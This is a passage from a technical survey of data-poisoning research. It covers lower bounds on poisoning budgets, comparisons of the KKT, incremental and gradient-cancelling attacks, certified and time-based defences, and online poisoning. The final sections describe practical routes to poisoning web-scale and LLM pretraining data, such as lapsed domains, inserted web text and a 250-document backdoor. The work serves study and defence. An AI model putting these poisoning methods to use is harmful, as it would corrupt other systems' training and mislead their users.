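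The choice of ε may also have weakened some of the bounds. The second run of the attack, which supplied the comparison models, stopped at the same ε as the first. On Dogfish, where ε was 2.0, those models may never have come near the target. At the strictest ε, the bound is 86 to 89 per cent of the number of points the attack used. It is 50 to 79 per cent at the middle ε and about half at the loosest. But the data sets differ in many other ways, so ε may not be the reason.

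Suya and colleagues repeated the calculation for digit models that the KKT attack had produced with the same numbers of points. The lower bounds were 856, 4,058 and 5,031, close to the 874, 3,850 and 4,904 for their own attack's models. They conclude that the KKT attack isn't very efficient either. However, the comparison models again came from runs of their own attack. A poor search would have lowered both sets of bounds, so their similarity doesn't help determine whether the attacks are inefficient or the bounds are loose.

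The same ambiguity arises in attacks on learned indexes, which use a fitted model to predict where a key is stored in a database. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) derives an upper limit on the damage and compares it with the damage from a greedy attack. The gap is sometimes large. The paper attributes part of it to the attack and part to the limit, whose derivation allows duplicate poison keys and swaps the order of a minimum and a maximum.

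### Comparison with the KKT attack

Suya and colleagues ran the KKT attack with the same target classifiers and the same number of poisoned points as their own attack. The table shows the resulting test accuracy in per cent, measured on the chosen group for Adult and on the whole test set for the other datasets. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack. The Adult groups for logistic regression differ from those for the SVM.

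| Target | SVM, KKT | SVM, incremental | Logistic, KKT | Logistic, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, group 1 | 15.4 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Adult, group 2 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| Adult, group 3 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 60.2 | 0.6 |
| Digits, 5% error | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| Digits, 10% error | 90.2 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 90.4 |
| Digits, 15% error | 82.7 | 85.9 | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 90.3 | 89.8 | 98.8 | 89.0 |
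| Dogfish, 20% error | 82.3 | 82.0 | 99.5 | 80.7 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 71.8 | 71.7 | 99.5 | 72.5 |

Against SVMs, the two attacks did about equally well at raising the overall error, and the KKT attack did better on the hardest digit target. The incremental attack was clearly better on Adult.

The KKT attack mostly failed against logistic regression. On Dogfish its poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the clean model, which was right 98.5 per cent of the time. Suya and colleagues attribute the failure to the KKT attack's non-convex objective. The search in their own attack is also non-convex for logistic loss, but they found it much easier. Their attack used 756 to 3,907 points on the digits and 62 to 181 on Dogfish.

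The KKT attack was sometimes weaker with more poisoning points. On the first Adult group, the SVM's accuracy was 1.1 per cent with 80 per cent of the points but 15.4 per cent with all of them. The attack solves a separate optimisation problem for each number of points, so a larger number can lead to a worse solution.

The comparison favoured the incremental attack because the largest budget was the number of poisoned points that attack had used when it stopped. That budget may have been too small for the KKT attack, which is designed to match its target classifier exactly.

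Suya and colleagues also compared their attack with objective-driven ones, using a better-chosen target classifier. With poisoning points equal to 30 per cent of the number of clean digits, their attack reduced the SVM's accuracy to 84.3 per cent. The min-max attack, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017, reduced it to 92.9 per cent, and two gradient-based attacks left it near 97 per cent. The other attacks normally also try to evade defences, or tune their points on separate validation data, so Suya and colleagues adapted them for the comparison.

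Some data sets may be hard to poison with any attack. Suya's 2023 thesis, *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that some resist the best known attacks even without a defence. Resistance was strongest when the classes were well separated, each class varied little, and the attacker could choose from only a small set of permitted points. For attacks on a chosen group, difficulty was closely related to how far the loss of a model that misclassifies the group exceeds that of the clean model. That difference is also the main part of the numerator in the loss-comparison bound.

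### Thresholds on images with many classes

Lu and colleagues tested their threshold on larger problems. They made target models by editing the parameters of trained ones, used gradient cancelling to find poisoning points, and then trained a new model on the clean and poisoned data together. On the ten handwritten digits, they used logistic regression, a three-layer network and a convolutional network. They also used two deeper convolutional networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet.

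The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each model lost at different poisoning ratios. The "target" column gives the drop for the target model itself.

| Model | τ as reported | Ratio 0.03 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio τ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Three-layer network | 2.48 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
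| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 24.8 |

The five values of τ rely on the two-class constant, which is only a rule of thumb here. Four of them are above 1, so if they were true minimums, the attacker would need more poisoning points than clean points in those cases. With the proved constants, the thresholds fall to about 0.29, 0.63, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.10, in the table's order.

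At the reported τ, the poisoned models lost 92 to 98 per cent as much accuracy as their targets. Lu and colleagues take this as support for the two-class value, but a similar loss of accuracy does not mean that training produced the target's parameters. All five models also fell short of their targets at a ratio of 1. That ratio is above every proved threshold, so the theorem cannot explain the shortfall.

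At least some of the shortfall comes from gradient cancelling itself. The 2022 attack lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by 8.97 points at a ratio of 1. When gradient cancelling targeted the resulting model, it lowered accuracy by only 5.53 points at the same ratio. It came close to the earlier attack, with 8.35 points, only at a ratio of 2.33.

Lu and colleagues also tested two-class logistic regression, for which the threshold is exact. On 200 points in two dimensions, with targets that misclassify every point, gradient cancelling cut accuracy from 100 per cent to zero only when the ratio reached the target's threshold. They saw similar behaviour on a ten-dimensional data set and on the handwritten 1s and 7s. In higher dimensions, gradient cancelling converges less easily, and it tended to need a ratio further above the threshold.

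### Large losses far below the threshold

On the image data, accuracy fell substantially long before the ratio reached τ. At a ratio of 0.03, which is 1 to 3 per cent of the reported thresholds and well below all the proved ones, the models lost between 6 and 23 percentage points. At 0.1, logistic regression had lost 90 per cent as much accuracy as its target, and the other models had lost between 49 and 81 per cent as much as theirs.

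A model can therefore be vulnerable to a small amount of poison even when τ is high, because τ applies to one set of parameters and training can return a much less accurate model with different ones.

Halving the parameters of the logistic regression target leaves its predictions the same but makes them less confident, and its reported τ falls from 1.15 to 0.54. When Lu and colleagues aimed for this smaller target instead of the original at a ratio of 0.03, the loss of accuracy rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points. At a ratio of 1, the attack missed the smaller target but cut accuracy by 79.6 points, more than the 70.9 points that reaching it would have caused. For the two networks they tried, halving the target's parameters added only about 3 points to the loss at a ratio of 0.03.

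Gradient cancelling also lowered accuracy more than the other attacks in the comparison at every poisoning ratio. At a ratio of 0.03, the same group's 2022 attack lowered the five models' accuracy by 1.1 to 5.5 points, and gradient matching lowered it by 2.0 to 6.0 points.

### Features outside the normal range

The large losses in the table depend on poisoning points with unusual feature values. When Lu and colleagues clipped these points to the range of the clean training data, the attack on the digits lost roughly 40 to 60 per cent of its effect. At a ratio of 0.1, the loss fell from 63.8 to 26.8 points for logistic regression, from 9.8 to 5.1 for the three-layer network and from 20.1 to 12.5 for the convolutional one.

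For logistic regression, using ten times as many clipped points, at a ratio of 1, raised the loss only from 26.8 to 29.0 points. The threshold doesn't account for the effect of clipping, because its formula assumes that the attacker can use any features.

Suya and colleagues limited pixel values to between 0 and 1 in their digit experiments, so comparing their counts directly with the unclipped results would be misleading.

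Letting the attacker replace clean images instead of adding new ones had little effect. At a ratio of 0.03, it raised the loss for logistic regression from 22.97 to 23.10 points. But Lu and colleagues chose the images to remove at random, and an attacker who removed the most influential ones might do better.

### Newer work

Little work from 2025 or 2026 repeats these comparisons or tightens either bound. Xu and colleagues use τ to predict which images are easy to poison, and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* gives bounds for an attacker who changes labels.

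Attacks have continued to improve. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues differentiate through the whole training process to find how each poisoning point affects the final model. They report that their attack reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 78 per cent, while gradient cancelling reduces it only to 91 per cent. Lu and colleagues report a much larger loss from gradient cancelling, 13.7 points at a ratio of 0.03. Different experimental conditions, such as limits on pixel values, may explain the discrepancy.

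In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) take a different approach that could eventually give lower bounds for an attacker's goal rather than for a specific target model. They fix the number of poisoning points and their labels, then look for the features that maximise the trained model's loss on the clean data. Their solver also computes a dual bound, a loss that no choice of features can exceed. If the dual bound for 50 points is below the loss an attacker wants, 50 points with those labels are too few, whatever model the attacker aims for.

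It is hard to make the dual bound low enough to be useful. Logistic loss makes the problem non-convex, so Costa and colleagues rewrite the problem until its only non-convex parts are products of two variables, and derive limits on the size of each variable. On eight data sets, this gave substantially stronger dual bounds than a standard formulation in the same computing time, but it was still hard to prove that any attack was the best possible.

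## Defence guarantees and attackers who keep adding points

Defenders who want a proof usually have to fix a number too. A typical guarantee covers up to k changes to the training data but does not cover k + 1. If Levine and Feizi's voting system certifies a prediction against nine changes, a tenth may or may not flip it. An attacker who picks points one at a time can continue past k, and the defender usually learns how many were added only after training has finished. Bounds from differential privacy have no such cut-off, but they weaken with every change until they rule out nothing.

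### A certificate that depends on the budget

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage to a classifier at a given poisoning ratio n/N. The defender discards outliers, such as examples too far from their class average, and trains on the rest. With F as the set of examples that pass the filter, four steps give an upper limit on the trained model's average loss on clean data.

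1. Losses are never negative, so the model's total loss on the clean points is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoning points together.
2. Training minimises this combined loss, so it is no higher for the trained model than for any other model θ.
3. For a fixed θ, the most harmful poisoning set is n copies of the example in F on which θ has the highest loss.
4. The average clean loss of the trained model is therefore at most

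U(θ) = L(θ)/N + (n/N) · max over F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

This holds for every θ, so the defender looks for the θ with the lowest U. The best θ depends on n/N, because at a high ratio the defender needs a model without a very high loss on any permitted example. The search therefore needs the budget as an input. But the θ it finds also gives a valid limit at every other ratio, since only the multiplier changes. If the attacker adds one more point than the defender planned for, the limit rises by the highest loss divided by N, so the guarantee is weaker but still holds.

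In the running example with signed features between −1 and 1, the certificate for 21 poisoning points is 0.689. Any model that reverses the predictions has an average clean loss above 0.693, so 21 points cannot reverse them. The certificate for 22 points is 0.702, which does not rule out a reversal, although the attacker actually needs 81 points. Step 1 makes the certificate loose. The worst attack with 21 points raises the average clean loss only to 0.403, and the remaining 0.286 of the certificate is the model's loss on the poison.

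To find a good θ, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly pick the permitted example with the highest loss and move the model a small step towards fitting both that example and the clean data. The examples they pick also form an attack. The method resembles the incremental attack of Suya and colleagues, but each of its steps gives the new example a weight of n/N, so an attack for a small budget is not simply the first part of an attack for a larger one.

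With an ideal filter that knows the true class averages, the certified error at a ratio of 0.3 poisoned to clean points was at most 7 per cent on the handwritten 1s and 7s and 10 per cent on Dogfish. None of the attacks tried raised the actual error above 4 per cent. Film reviews were much easier to poison. Even with the same kind of filter, a ratio of 0.03 raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent.

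A real defender has to estimate the class averages from poisoned data, so the attacker can shift the estimates. The digit classifier was still safe at poisoning ratios up to 0.05, but at 0.3 an attack raised its error to 40 per cent. The certificates are also approximate, because they assume that the clean training loss is close to the test loss and that the filter removes few important clean points. Calculating them also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing a deployed system.

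### Measuring an attack in months

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that the number of poisoned points is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when adding more takes almost no extra effort. Someone who can post one poisoned example online can often post a thousand, and one person can pose as many different users. Defences may tolerate poison in at most 0.1 per cent of the data, so an attacker could quickly exceed the limit.

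Their alternative uses each example's birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. They assume that attackers cannot set these dates directly, so no poisoned example can have a date from before the attack began. Two measures follow:

- Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

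If collection ends in December and the poisoned examples date from September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two.

One defence trains a new classifier every month on recent data only, and the latest classifiers vote. Suppose 24 classifiers vote, each trained on a different month's data. If the attack began within the last eight months, the oldest 16 were trained on data from before it, however many examples the attacker has added or deleted since. If 13 of those 16 vote for "politics" and 3 for "travel", "politics" wins even if the attacker controls the other eight, because "travel" can get at most 11 votes.

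A limit on duration is harder to use because the poisoned months could be anywhere in the two years, so the defender has to check every possible position. If each classifier trains on several months of data, a single poisoned month also affects several votes.

Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the classifiers sorted into 41 categories. A classifier trained on the latest month was right 54 per cent of the time. When 24 monthly classifiers voted, a sizeable share of the test headlines was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

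The defender still has to fix a limit, now measured in months, and an attacker who starts two years early can affect every classifier. The method also relies on old classifiers, which may be out of date. When Wang and Feizi trained on the latest twelve months instead of only the latest month, accuracy on world news fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

### Three situations called "online"

Researchers use the word "online" for attacks that differ in what the attacker can see.

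An attacker may plan the whole poisoning set in advance and then release it in parts. The schedule does not affect the minimiser if the victim trains only once, at the end, on all the data. If the victim retrains along the way, the schedule affects the intermediate models, but the attacker does not revise later points in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) places Wang and Feizi's attacker in this category. Wang and Feizi's guarantee also covers attackers who adapt, because the proof allows any change to the data from the affected months. Watching the classifiers and reacting therefore gives an attacker no advantage against the guarantee, as long as the honest contributors do not react too.

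In the incremental attack of Suya and colleagues, the attacker also never contacts the victim, because the attacker only simulates the retraining on a fixed clean set.

In the remaining case, a learner updates its model on each arriving point and then discards the point, while an attacker watches the model and decides what to send next. The lower bounds for named models do not apply here because the learner never minimises a total loss over all the data.

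In the running example, suppose such a learner has reached the clean weight of ln 9 and takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on every new point. If 58 points with a signed feature of −1 arrive in a row, the weight falls to −1. The attacker needs 58 points whether the learner trained on a hundred clean points beforehand or a million, because the learner keeps only the current weight. If the learner instead retrained on all its data, the attacker would need 235 poisoning points to reach the same weight after a hundred clean points, and about 2.35 million after a million.

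The damage also fades faster. Once the attacker stops adding poisoned points, about 20 typical clean points bring the weight back to zero. To hold the weight near −1, the attacker has to supply about 70 per cent of all arriving points, the same share as 235 poisoned points among 335.

### Attacks on a stream

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) keeps a fixed budget. The attacker may alter at most K points in the stream but may not add any. Because the attacker knows the whole stream and its order in advance, it can work out every change before the stream starts, without watching the learner. It aims to damage either the final model or all the models along the way.

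Wang and Chaudhuri ran their attacks on streams of 400 points from four data sets. In most cases, attacks that took the order into account lowered accuracy more than label flipping or an attack designed for ordinary training. The best positions to alter depended on the learner's step size. When steps stayed constant or shrank slowly and only the final model mattered, the attacks mostly altered points near the end. When steps shrank quickly, they altered points near the start, since later points hardly moved the model. Wang and Chaudhuri did not prove that a smaller K would fail. They suggest averaging many successive models so that no single model depends heavily on a few points, but they did not test this.

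In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) derived conditions under which four standard defences allow or resist rapid poisoning. They found that the outcome against a weaker, more realistic attacker depends on how easy the learning problem is.

An attack model can penalize changes to the data instead of setting a budget for them. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), the attacker may alter every arriving point, but larger changes carry larger penalties. The attacker also incurs a penalty at every step where the model is far from the attacker's goal, and tries to keep the total low, with later penalties counting for less. The attacker knows the learner's update rule and the past data, but not the future data or the distribution they come from.

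At each step, the attacker estimates the distribution from the points so far, plans a series of changes, makes only the first of them and then plans again. Zhang and colleagues prove that not knowing the true distribution costs the attacker at most

γ · c · d / (1 − γ)²,

where c is the highest possible cost of one step, d is the total absolute difference between the estimated and true distributions, and γ is the factor by which costs count for less with each step. In the experiments γ was 0.99. The total cost can then never exceed 100c, and the formula gives a lower figure only if d is below about 0.01, so the estimate has to be very accurate before the theorem is useful.

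The attacks did much better than the theorem guarantees. On artificial data, the total cost was 3,643 without an attack, 1,265 for the planning attacker and 1,256 for an attacker who knew the whole stream. An attacker who minimised only the current step's cost did little better than no attack, at 3,372. One altered point barely moves the model, so a large change rarely lowers that step's cost. The planning attacker makes large changes early and then holds the model in place with small ones. On ten real data streams, it matched the attacker who knew the whole stream on the seven where it could plan 80 steps ahead.

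### A certificate against an attacker who watches

Bose and colleagues prove a limit that holds even if the attacker sees every update. They fix the probability p that each arriving point is poisoned, rather than the total number of poisoned points, which has no cap. The attacker chooses what each poisoned point contains from a permitted set. At p = 1 per cent, a million arrivals include about 10,000 poisoned points.

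The proof uses a score λ(θ), which the defender can choose freely.

1. Let θ′ be the model after one update from θ. For every possible model and every permitted poisoning point, calculate the attacker's gain at θ, plus the expected value of λ(θ′), minus λ(θ). Let B be the highest value.
2. At every step, the attacker's gain is then at most B plus λ before the update minus the expected λ after it.
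3. Add these inequalities over T steps. The scores cancel except for the first and last, so the average gain is at most B plus their difference divided by T.
4. If the scores stay bounded, that difference becomes negligible as T grows, and the long-run average gain is at most B.

B covers every model and every permitted point, so it doesn't matter how the attacker reacts to what they see. Computing B is difficult. Using a quadratic λ, Bose and colleagues obtain convex problems for a learner that estimates an average and for one that trains a linear classifier with hinge loss. They leave neural networks to future work.

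Bose and colleagues tested linear classifiers on three image data sets with p between 1 and 5 per cent, and the loss under every attack stayed below the certificate. The attacks were simple, such as flipped labels and short gradient searches, so the true worst case could be anywhere between the measured loss and the certificate. They also used the certificate to choose the step size and penalty, and poor choices left the learner much more vulnerable.

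The certificate does not cover attackers who can time their points or raise their share of the stream. In the running example, 58 poisoning points in a row are practically impossible at p = 5 per cent, but an attacker with many accounts might be able to send them all at once. The certificate also limits only the long-run average, so it could hold despite a short period of bad predictions.

### How much outsiders can insert

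Evidence about how many points an attacker could realistically poison comes mainly from data collected on the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image collections that are published as lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had lapsed and were for sale. For about $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second.

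In a local experiment that affected nobody else, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images. The model trained on the altered data misclassified a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts. They also searched two of the ten data sets they studied for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten data sets adopted checks that let users detect altered images.

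This kind of replacement would also undermine a defence based on birth dates if the defender took the dates from the published list. An address may have been on the list for years, while the poisoned image now stored there is new. Dating each image by when it was downloaded would avoid this problem, but a defender who downloads the whole collection at once would have nearly the same date for every image.

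Text that an outsider adds to other people's web pages can be lost at several stages before it reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated these losses by simulation, without posting anything. About 3.4 per cent of sampled pages had a suitable place for public contributions. The inserted text survived extraction from 71.9 per cent of those pages, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to clean training data. At these rates, the text would reach the training data from about 0.13 per cent of the sampled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in one large training corpus.

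Each attempt has a 0.13 per cent chance of success, so the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Lower bounds and guarantees count only the points that reach training. The 0.13 per cent may be too high, since it treats every page with a place for contributions as open to the attacker, and moderators may delete what the attacker adds. The filters offered little specific protection. They removed most pages whether or not the pages contained poison, and 7.2 per cent passed with their original contributions in place.

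Whether such amounts are enough depends on the attacker's aim. Those 250 documents would be enough for the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Producing the specific SVM models that Suya and colleagues targeted took poisoned points equal to at least 0.8 per cent of the clean set. That is more than the shares estimated for web data, but in the smallest data set it meant only 15 photographs, which may be easy to submit.

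Some people already use tools that publish false text and code to harm AI training, or endless generated pages to slow down the programs that collect web data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for the output of such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training text. They found 564 distinct documents, collected between January and June 2026, from three sites that all belonged to the tools' developers. They found none from the five other sites they checked. Only 14 of the documents came from a service designed to poison models, and the rest came from sites meant to slow down data collection.

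They also found one such page in FineWeb, a published training data set that developers had already filtered. Filtering may stop even less of the poisoned code. Annotators checked code samples by hand and found errors such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5 per cent of them. Yet 93.6 per cent of the service's code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code.
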